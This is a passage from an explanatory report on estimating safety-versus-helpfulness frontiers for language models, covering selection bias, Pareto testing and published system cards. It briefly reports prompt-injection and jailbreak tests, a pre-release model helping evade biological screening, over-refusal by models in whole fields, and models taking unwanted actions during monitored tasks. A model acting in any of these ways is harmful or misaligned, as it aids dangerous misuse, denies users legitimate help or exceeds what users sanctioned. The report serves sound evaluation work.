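A developer can plot only test results, not true failure probabilities, and some of the models that look undominated were lucky in the test. The estimated frontier is therefore too optimistic, a problem known as selection bias or the winner's curse.

Suppose five checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a developer tests each on 2,000 prompts. Each should fail about twice. A given checkpoint has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of the five does is

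$$1 - \big(1 - 0.999^{2000}\big)^5 \approx 52\%$$

The developer would plot the checkpoint with the lowest measured failure rate as the safe end of the curve, although it is no safer than the other four. Over many repetitions, the lowest of the five measured rates averages about 1 in 3,600.

Noise can even make a tradeoff appear where none exists. Suppose the five checkpoints are also equally useful, and independent test noise makes their usefulness scores differ slightly. The true frontier is then a single point. But about 68% of the time, some other checkpoint has a lower failure count than the one with the highest usefulness score. The chart then shows two or more undominated points, and the ones with fewer failures have lower usefulness scores, as they would in a real tradeoff.

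Confidence bounds have the same problem. By the rule of three, a checkpoint with no failures in 2,000 answers has a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 670. That bound is valid if the checkpoint was chosen before the test. But if all five checkpoints failed at that rate, at least one would show no failures about 23% of the time, so a developer who reports only the best one can be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Using a 99% bound for each checkpoint restores the 95% guarantee for all five together, but raises the bound to about 1 in 430.

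### How large the bias is

For scores with roughly bell-shaped errors, such as average usefulness, there is a simple formula. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a version of it for systems that rewrite their own instructions. Suppose the true scores of $K$ candidates have a standard deviation of $s$, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$. On average, the best measured score exceeds that candidate's true score by

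$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 16 equally good candidates and an error of 1 point, the winner looks 1.77 points better than it is. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the overestimate falls to 0.79 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations, where the bias was largest for small samples and near-ties. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are often nearly tied.

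Hu and Tang also measured the bias. Their systems proposed new instructions for a language model and kept a proposal if it scored better on a small test set, which they reused many times. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These systems selected on accuracy alone, so the figures show how strong the effect can be but don't apply directly to a frontier.

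Uneven testing makes the bias worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when some candidates have noisier scores than others, a fixed cutoff admits too many of the noisy ones. A checkpoint with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 500 answers, but only a 0.7% chance in 5,000. A chart that mixes the two test sizes will tend to make the least tested checkpoints look safest.

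The most direct remedy is to retest the selected models on new prompts. On 2,000 new prompts, the lucky checkpoint would again fail about twice on average. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias in a system's reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A retest can also show that a frontier was mostly due to luck. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) describes noisy simulations in which the points on the apparent front were the best outliers from wide distributions of possible results. At higher noise levels the fronts looked reasonable, but re-evaluating the same solutions didn't reproduce them.

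### Which errors more samples reduce

Sampling error is only one of four kinds of error in a measured failure rate.

| Source of error | More answers to the same prompts | More prompts | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the answers | reduces it | reduces it | importance sampling |
| Choice of test prompts | no effect | reduces it, if they resemble real requests | sampling real requests |
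| Variation between training seeds | no effect | no effect | repeating the training |
| Judge error | no effect | no effect | human checks of the verdicts |

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. If a developer trains the same recipe $R$ times and tests every resulting model on the same $m$ prompts with $k$ answers to each, the variance of the recipe's estimated failure rate is roughly

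$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{R\,m\,k}$$

This ignores the possibility that different runs fail on different prompts. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the last term. The first term matters for a recipe curve, which describes what a recipe tends to produce, but it is irrelevant to the failure rate of one released network because that network is already fixed.

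Variation between training seeds can be larger than sampling error. In Entesari and Fazlyab's poisoned-data tests, their method's accuracy on school maths problems had a standard deviation of 11 points over three seeds. Sampling 200 questions at random would account for only about 3 points, so most of the spread probably came from training. A developer who trains three times and plots the best result adds another round of selection.

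The choice of prompts distorts comparisons between checkpoints less if every checkpoint answers the same ones. An unusually hard set then raises all the failure rates and mostly preserves their order.

Judge error is a bias, so it doesn't appear in the variance formula. If the judge wrongly flags the same share of safe answers from every model, all the points move by about the same amount. If the shares differ, the order can change. Suppose one checkpoint truly fails on 1.0 in 1,000 answers, and the judge wrongly flags another 2.0 because the checkpoint discusses sensitive subjects in detail. A second checkpoint truly fails on 1.5 in 1,000, but the judge wrongly flags only 0.5 because it gives curt refusals. The measured rates are 3 and 2 in 1,000, so the safer checkpoint looks worse, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. *Decision System Engineering*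 notes that when there are many checkpoints, the winner is selected partly because the bias favors it.

### Putting uncertainty on the curve

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to give every point two intervals, one for usefulness and one for failure probability, which form a box. Each 95% interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time, so on a chart with five points, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses could be as high as 50%. With 99.5% intervals, all ten contain their true values at least 95% of the time. If the worst corner of one box is better on both measures than the best corner of another, the first model almost certainly dominates the second.

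The same idea works for other tail measures. In *Bounding Box-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures under Input Uncertainty*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2023) build boxes for quantities including value-at-risk and CVaR. They first find upper and lower limits for the outcome under every condition, then compute the risk measure once from the upper limits and once from the lower.

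When boxes overlap, as they often do, it is more useful to give the probability that each model is undominated. *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts* (Trappler, Helbert and Le Riche, 2025) defines this probability for engineering designs whose performance depends on uncertain conditions. The same calculation works for test noise. The developer simulates many sets of true values that fit the test results, finds the frontier in each set, and counts how often each model is on it. The example below uses three invented checkpoints and assumes that errors are independent and that all failure rates were equally plausible before the test.

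| Checkpoint | Usefulness (standard error 0.5) | Failures in 20,000 answers | Probability of being undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 82 | 12 | 94% |
| G | 81 | 8 | 82% |
| H | 78 | 30 | below 0.1% |

An ordinary chart would show F and G as a tradeoff and omit H. The probabilities support omitting H, but there is an 18% chance that G isn't on the frontier, almost entirely because F might be better than G on both measures.

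Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, draw bands around the whole front. Their method starts from a reference point that is worse than the models of interest on both measures, and draws rays from it towards better values. Write $y_{i,1}$ and $y_{i,2}$ for model $i$'s usefulness and safety, both scaled so that higher is better, $\eta$ for the reference point and $\lambda$ for a ray's direction. The distance along the ray to the front is

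$$\ell_\lambda = \max_i\, \min\left\{\frac{y_{i,1}-\eta_1}{\lambda_1},\; \frac{y_{i,2}-\eta_2}{\lambda_2}\right\}$$

Each simulated set of true values gives one distance per ray. The average distances form a mean front, and adding or subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation gives the edges of a band. The band's percentage applies to each ray separately, so the true front can fall outside the band on at least one ray more often than that percentage implies. Tu and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the reference point and on any nonlinear rescaling of the axes, so a developer has to state both.

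The probabilities and bands don't automatically remove selection bias. Each simulated front takes the best of many uncertain values, so if the simulations are centred on the raw test results, the mean front will be at least as optimistic as the original chart. To reduce this bias, the statistical model has to use results from the other checkpoints when estimating each checkpoint's failure rate. In the opening example, the five checkpoints should have about ten failures in 10,000 answers between them. A statistical model that assumes similar checkpoints have similar failure rates would move the estimate for the checkpoint with no observed failures towards 1 in 1,000.

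For a recipe curve, the developer can fit smooth functions that predict usefulness and the logarithm of the failure probability from the training setting. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The fit should use the failure counts directly, because the logarithm of a measured rate of zero is undefined. These models can also fit poorly. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) used them to select the best designs from noisy tests and found that the quality of the selected set depended on the fit. For several methods, the set got worse as testing continued.

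### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes a curve in one number, the area that its points dominate up to a fixed reference point. If one set of points dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, because curves that cross can also have different hypervolumes.

Take the three undominated models from the background section, which had usefulness scores of 90, 86 and 75 and failure rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. With a reference point at a usefulness of 60 and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the area is a sum of three rectangles:

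$$0.009 \times 30 \;+\; 0.0008 \times 26 \;+\; 0.00018 \times 15 \;=\; 0.2935$$

The safest model contributes only the last rectangle, less than 1% of the total. The next table compares two possible improvements to the curve on linear and logarithmic failure axes.

| Improvement | Increase in hypervolume, ordinary axis | Increase, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest model becomes 1 point more useful | 3.1% | 1.6% |
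| Safest model fails a tenth as often | 0.09% | 24% |

On the ordinary axis, cutting the safest model's failures by a factor of ten barely moves its point, because all the low failure rates sit close together. On the logarithmic axis, every tenfold cut covers the same distance. Using that axis implies that going from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million matters as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which many people would dispute.

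The logarithmic axis also makes the hypervolume very sensitive to luck. A checkpoint with no observed failures would have an infinite hypervolume, so the developer should use the upper confidence bound on its failure rate instead of zero. Even then, adding a point can never lower the hypervolume, so a developer who tests 50 identical checkpoints will on average report a higher hypervolume than one who tests five equally thoroughly.

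### Pareto testing

A developer who wants to release a model usually needs less than the whole curve. The question is which of the promising models meet a limit on failures. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, answer it with a stated probability of error, even when there are many candidates. For a limit $\alpha$ on the failure probability and a tolerance $\delta$, such as 5%, the procedure is:

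1. Split the test data at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, estimate usefulness and failure probability for every candidate, and keep the undominated ones.
3. Still using the first half, order these from most to least likely to meet the limit.
4. On the second half, test the candidates in that order. A candidate passes if its p-value is below $\delta$. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few failures if its true failure probability were exactly $\alpha$.
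5. Stop at the first candidate that doesn't pass, and keep those before it.
6. Choose the most useful of the survivors.

Testing many candidates would normally require a stricter threshold for each, as with the 99% bounds for the five checkpoints. Testing in a fixed order makes that unnecessary. The first candidate in the order that truly breaks the limit passes its test with probability at most $\delta$, and if it fails, testing stops before reaching any later candidate. The chance of keeping any candidate that breaks the limit is therefore at most $\delta$, however long the list. The high-confidence training constraint described earlier does not have this guarantee.

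In the opening example, suppose the limit is 1 failure in 2,000 answers, so all five checkpoints exceed it. A developer who relied on the first test would accept at least one of them 52% of the time. With $\delta$ = 5%, a checkpoint must give about 6,000 new answers without a failure to pass. A checkpoint with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.25% chance of passing.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried the procedure on BERT, an early language model, by skipping parts of its computation to save time. They had 6,480 configurations and wanted to limit the loss of accuracy, accepting a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. In a detailed comparison on one task, choosing the configuration that needed the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit broke it more than 10% of the time on new data. Procedures with a proper test stayed within the 10% tolerance, and of these, Pareto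 testing found the configurations that needed the least computation across five tasks. They also prove that any random mixture of the configurations that pass the test meets the limit, so a developer can use a mixture policy without another test.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) places the method within a broader framework called learn-then-test, which certifies a candidate setting only if it can reject the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit. One variant arranges the candidates in a branching graph, using prior beliefs about which are more reliable. In a test with 100 prompt templates for classifying film reviews, it found shorter reliable templates than ordinary Pareto testing. But the variant controls the expected share of bad candidates among those it certifies, not the chance of certifying any.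 At a 10% level, one in ten certified models could break the limit on average, which is a weak guarantee if the failures are catastrophic.

The guarantee assumes that test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as real requests, that nobody used the second half to choose or order the candidates, and that the judge's verdicts are correct. The first assumption fails if attackers adapt after release. The guarantee covers only the limit on failures, so a survivor may still be dominated. The survivor with the highest usefulness score probably scored that high partly by luck.

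### The cost of a one-in-a-million limit

At a limit of one in a million and a tolerance of 5%, each candidate needs the usual three million or so answers without a failure, all from the second half of the data. That figure comes from the exact p-value that Farzaneh and Simeone describe for yes-or-no failures. They also describe a simpler p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that works for any bounded loss but would need about 1.5 trillion answers, even with no failures.

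Stopping at the first unsuccessful test also makes it harder for a whole sequence of safe models to pass. If ten models each fail once in ten million answers, all ten pass only about 5% of the time, although each is ten times safer than the limit. With 7.75 million answers per model, or almost 78 million in total, the test can allow up to three failures per model, and the chance that all ten pass rises to about 92%.

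The first half can take much less work. A small test can't order models with such low failure rates, because nearly all the models will show no failures. But the guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance, so the developer could order the models by the strength of the safety penalty in training, or by an average harm score. A poor order makes the procedure stop too early, but it doesn't make the procedure certify unsafe models more often.

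### Where to spend a fixed budget

Testing every model equally wastes most of the budget on models whose position is already clear. The number of answers needed to tell two failure rates apart, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for each model. Telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,100 answers, and telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000. For 1 in a million against 1 in 2 million, it takes about 47 million.

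An estimated frontier can include a dominated option or exclude an undominated one, as *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) points out. Under one rule in that review, the next samples go to the option most likely to change the observed frontier. Ghasemzadeh and van Beek (2025), in *NOSTRA*, instead concentrate sampling on the regions most likely to be on the frontier, and report better results than existing methods on two noisy test functions. For a finite set of checkpoints, the first rule seems preferable because a checkpoint that is almost certainly undominated doesn't need more testing to stay on the frontier.

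In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) test language models in rounds and drop each one as soon as its status is clear. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between competing models, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. On three sets of recorded human preferences, the same procedure without dropping models needed between 4 and 17 times as many comparisons. The advantage over another baseline was only 20% on one dataset, and dropping models early saved almost nothing in simulations where all the dominated models were equally hard to rule out.

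*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to divide a fixed testing budget among 14 language-model configurations scored for accuracy and speed. At the largest budget, the paper's method identified the wrong frontier in 0.4% of trials on school maths problems, compared with 2.6% for equal testing. On questions about everyday physics, the figures were 14.8% and 27.0%. Equal testing was competitive at the smallest budgets, where early results are too noisy to justify dropping any configuration. Both studies treated the frontier in their recorded data as the true one, so they measure only sampling error, and neither included rare failures.

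When there is also a limit on failures, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, check which models meet it and compare the models at the same time. This works considerably better than first finding the models that meet the limit and then comparing only those. One reason is that if a model that meets the limit clearly dominates another, the developer can drop the second without finding out whether it meets the limit too.

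Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a budget of 2 million judged answers. Equal testing gives each checkpoint 100,000 answers, which is too few to certify any of them, since even a test without failures needs about 300,000. A staged plan could look like this:

| Stage | Checkpoints | Answers each | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | drop those clearly over the limit or clearly dominated |
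| 2 | 6 | 50,000 | 300,000 | compare close rivals and fix the order |
| 3 | 3 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | test against the limit on new prompts |

In the first stage, a checkpoint that fails once in 1,000 answers will show about ten failures. A checkpoint exactly at the failure-rate limit would show three or more in only about one in 6,500 tests, so it is safe to drop any checkpoint that shows three or more. In the last stage, a checkpoint passes if it fails at most once, and a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 1 in a million has a 91% chance of passing.

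The final stage needs new answers because the developer used the earlier ones to help choose the finalists. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an alternative that uses e-processes, which are running totals of evidence that remain valid however often the developer looks at them. These let the developer decide after each batch which checkpoint to test next, and stop as soon as enough have passed.

Checkpoints whose failure rate exceeds the limit can still belong on the published curve if no other checkpoint dominates them. They also need the fewest answers to measure well, since at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 100,000 answers yield 100 failures.

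## What measured frontiers show and what developers publish

Safety training doesn't have to reduce helpfulness, and two well-documented experiments had different results. In one, training that made AI agents safer generally made them less helpful. In the other, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests and reported gains in both safety and helpfulness.

### Training agents for safety, helpfulness or both

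*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut, tests models that use tools on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate, so the danger comes from how the agent carries them out. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

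Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The training targeted safety only, helpfulness only, one and then the other, or the average of the two scores. Each trained model was tested on 72 tasks that were not in its training data, and a different evaluator from the one used for that data scored the results. With two penalty strengths, three random splits of the tasks and some technical variations, the experiment covered 480 configurations and took about 400 GPU-days.

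To measure how much safety survived later helpfulness training, Plaut used

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where each $S$ is the average safety score after that training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it undid all the gains. The average was 0.84 at both penalty strengths, with 95% intervals of 0.79 to 0.90 and 0.76 to 0.94. In the opposite order, helpfulness gains almost disappeared, with a persistence of 0.11 and 0.04.

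Across all trained models, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$), and no kind of training clearly improved both.

That line probably isn't a limit on what agents can do. With one evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and 1.39 before any of this training. The training data included attempts by models that did well on both, but the trained models didn't learn to match them. The reason may be DPO, or that there were far fewer usable pairs for training on both goals at once. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would make safety look more persistent than it is.

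### Answers between compliance and refusal

OpenAI's older method, refusal training, taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

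Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy earns 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have a helpfulness of 0.1 and earn 0.1, while a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. Multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't impose a strict safety constraint, though, because a fully helpful answer with a borderline safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the general explanation.

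Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

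People also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

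The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

These are gains on both measures, but the helpfulness measure is narrow. The AI judge scored only safe answers to safety-related prompts, so the results don't cover average helpfulness on ordinary requests. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2. The gain on malicious prompts was more than a full point in the controlled comparison, but part of it may therefore come from advice that users didn't ask for. The new method also did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mild.

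### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Both results can be right, because training can change how often a model gives each kind of answer or teach it to give a better kind. ToolEmu's typical scores show the difference.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task in an unsafe way | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
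| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

An agent that refuses half its tasks and completes the other half unsafely averages at most 2 for safety and 1.5 for helpfulness. Refusing more often moves its scores along a line towards 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that always offers options does better on both measures, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Plaut's models sometimes learned to offer options, as with the metformin request, but evidently not often enough to leave the downward line between safety and helpfulness. Safe-completion training rewards intermediate answers directly, which can shift the whole tradeoff curve.

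Some of the conflict remains whatever the training method, because the text of a request often isn't enough to identify who sent it. Suppose 95 in 100 people who ask a certain question have harmless reasons. If the model answers a share $c$ of these requests in full and refuses the rest, it helps $95c$ harmless users and $5c$ dangerous ones. No choice of $c$ helps harmless users without also helping dangerous ones. Now suppose a partial answer has 70% of the value of a full one for harmless users and 5% for dangerous ones. Giving it every time provides the equivalent of 66.5 full answers to harmless users and 0.25 to dangerous ones. To keep the risk that low with full answers, the model could answer only 5% of requests, which would help 4.75 harmless users. Partial answers make the tradeoff much less severe, and the choice becomes how much detail to include.

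A similar conflict can come from the training data. Suppose one request appears with a full answer in the helpfulness data and with a refusal in the safety data, and refusals make up a share $w$ of its examples. Training a model to imitate both maximises

$$(1-w)\,\ln \pi(\text{answer}\,|\,x) + w\,\ln \pi(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)$$

The best policy refuses with probability $w$, so every percentage point of added safety on this request removes a point of compliance. A request that appears in only one dataset causes no such conflict if the network can treat it separately. But networks use the same parameters for many requests, so training on one changes the answers to similar ones. Larger networks can separate requests more finely, which may be why Bai and colleagues found less tension in their larger reward models.

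A method that shifts the tradeoff curve still leaves a tradeoff, and OpenAI's comparison has only one model per method. The reward $h \cdot s$ has no setting for how heavily safety counts, but a developer could add one by using $h \cdot s^k$ and training at several values of $k$. At $k = 3$, the borderline answer would score 0.34 instead of 0.7, below the general explanation. Without such a series, nobody knows whether safe-completion training is better at every failure rate or only near the one OpenAI chose.

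### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of the tests it ran on a new model. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that developers mostly reported narrow sets of safety tests of their own choosing. They cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

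One of these was XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, so it barely distinguishes between them. Because the test has 450 items, even a model with a perfect score could still have an error rate of about 1 in 150.

Developers now write harder tests of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model stays within the safety policy on difficult conversations modelled on real use. Its "Safety Pareto chart" plots the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. The chart improves on single scores, but successive models differ in much more than their balance between safety and helpfulness, so it can't show how much helpfulness Astra would gain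 or lose if that balance were changed.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. In another test, an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. This gives a curve, but it shows how the pass rate changes with the number of attempts, not with helpfulness. A model with a 1% chance of failing each independent attempt would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

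OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk, so the released model has at least two operating points. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fuller account would give the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests for both flagged and unflagged users.

Outside testers sometimes measure several configurations of one model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the same network with full safeguards, without the separate biological classifiers, and with no biological safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the screening of biological orders. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards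 had refused throughout, so testing only these versions would have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides independent safety figures for Google's models, measuring how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a chemical rate of 1.4%. These numbers don't show which model has the better tradeoff, because a model that refused every chemistry question would score 0%.

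The helpfulness lost to strict safeguards often shows up in capability tests run by outside groups. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes such tests of Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. A developer could report a very low over-refusal rate across all users while biologists got almost no answers, so the usefulness axis needs to show results by field as well as an average.

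### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines both goals in one score. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five component tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four come from public evaluations, and the firm developed the last to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. At launch the index covered 56 models. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

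The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Any such average lets a gain in one share offset a loss in the other at a fixed rate. If refusals counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7. So would a model at 93% and 92%, although it complies with seven times as many harmful requests.

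The index is also insensitive to rare failures. With the same weights, cutting harmful compliance from 1% to 0.1% would add 0.6 points to the score, as much as answering 1.8% more of the harmless requests. OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where hidden text in a web page or document is meant to redirect the model, show how percentages can understate progress. Astra succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for the previous model. The gain is less than 4 points, but Astra failed about 18 times less often.

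Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without separate safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate a determined attacker, who would leave the classifiers out. But it compares whole services with models alone, so the results don't isolate the effect of training.

### Why many vendors' models don't form one vendor's frontier

Plotting the share of harmful requests refused against the share of harmless requests answered for dozens of models shows a customer which models no other model beats on both measures. It doesn't show what a developer could achieve by changing its own settings. Suppose vendor A's model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones, while vendor B's refuses 95% and answers 95%. Vendor A might not be able to match vendor B by relaxing its own model, because it doesn't have vendor B's data,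 network or training methods. If it refused 4 points fewer harmful requests, it might answer 2 points more harmless ones, or 12, rather than the 10 implied by a line between the two models.

The comparison can even give the wrong sign for the relationship between safety and helpfulness. Plaut published average scores for 19 open models and variants before any further training. With one of the evaluators, the correlation between their safety and helpfulness scores was about +0.88, because the more capable models tended to do better at both. Among the models that Plaut trained, the correlation was about −0.88. Someone who looked only at the first group would expect safety training not to reduce helpfulness.

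### From risky test prompts to real use

The largest gap in what developers publish is that nearly all these rates are percentages of test prompts, mostly chosen because they are risky or difficult. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its difficult conversations are not representative of average production traffic. It built that test from cases its existing models handled badly and ran the model without the surrounding safeguards. Both choices help developers find weaknesses, but they probably make the measured rate much higher than the rate in use.

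Converting a test's failure rate into a rare-failure probability requires knowing what share of real requests resemble the test. If one request in 100,000 were a chemical-weapons jailbreak like Gray Swan's, a failure rate of 1.4% would add about 0.14 failures per million requests. If the share were one in 1,000, the same rate would add 14. Developers can estimate this share from their own traffic, but outsiders can't.

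Two published figures are closer to real use. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. If a test of that size found no failures, it could support an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the failure rate. In the card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model took certain unwanted actions to complete users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is the kind of figure needed to estimate a deployment probability, because it counts events in actual use. But it could still mean up to 100 events per million completions, plus any that the monitor missed.

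### What a usable frontier report would contain

A developer could publish a useful curve in one table and a page or two of explanation. In the invented example below, the developer trained five models that differ only in the weight on a learned harm score. Each model then answered a million requests sampled from users of the developer's previous model.

| Weight on harm score | Average usefulness (95% interval) | Harmless requests refused | Confirmed failures per million (95% interval) |
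|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 ± 0.5 | 0.2% | 400 (362–441) |
| 3 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 0.4% | 100 (81–122) |
| 10 (released) | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 1.1% | 9 (4–17) |
| 30 | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 3.5% | 12 (6–21) |
| 100 | 74.2 ± 0.5 | 7.8% | 2 (0.2–7) |

The explanation should define both axes. For usefulness, readers need to know which requests the developer used, who or what scored the answers, and how refusals and answers from a fallback model count toward the score. For failures, they need the definition of a serious failure, the dates and countries of the sampled requests, and the share that came from each type of user. The developer should also describe the instructions and classifiers used with the model during the test, because the table doesn't describe the released service if that service uses different ones.

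The model with a weight of 30 belongs in the table even though the released model beats it on both measures. Its failure count may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap, and leaving it out would make the curve look smoother than it is. The developer should also list any other models it trained and abandoned, so that readers can allow for selection bias.

If people reviewed every answer the judge flagged, and the judge had caught 80% of a separate set of known failures, the released model's 9 confirmed failures would suggest a true rate of about 11 per million. Readers should also know how the developer found the known failures.

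The developer should test the released model again because it chose that model partly for its low failure count. If the model fails 24 times in 3 million new requests, the new estimate is 8 failures per million, with an interval of 5 to 12. Correcting for failures the judge missed raises this to about 10 per million, with an interval of 6 to 15. The developer should quote this corrected estimate for the released model, but the first table is still useful for comparing settings.

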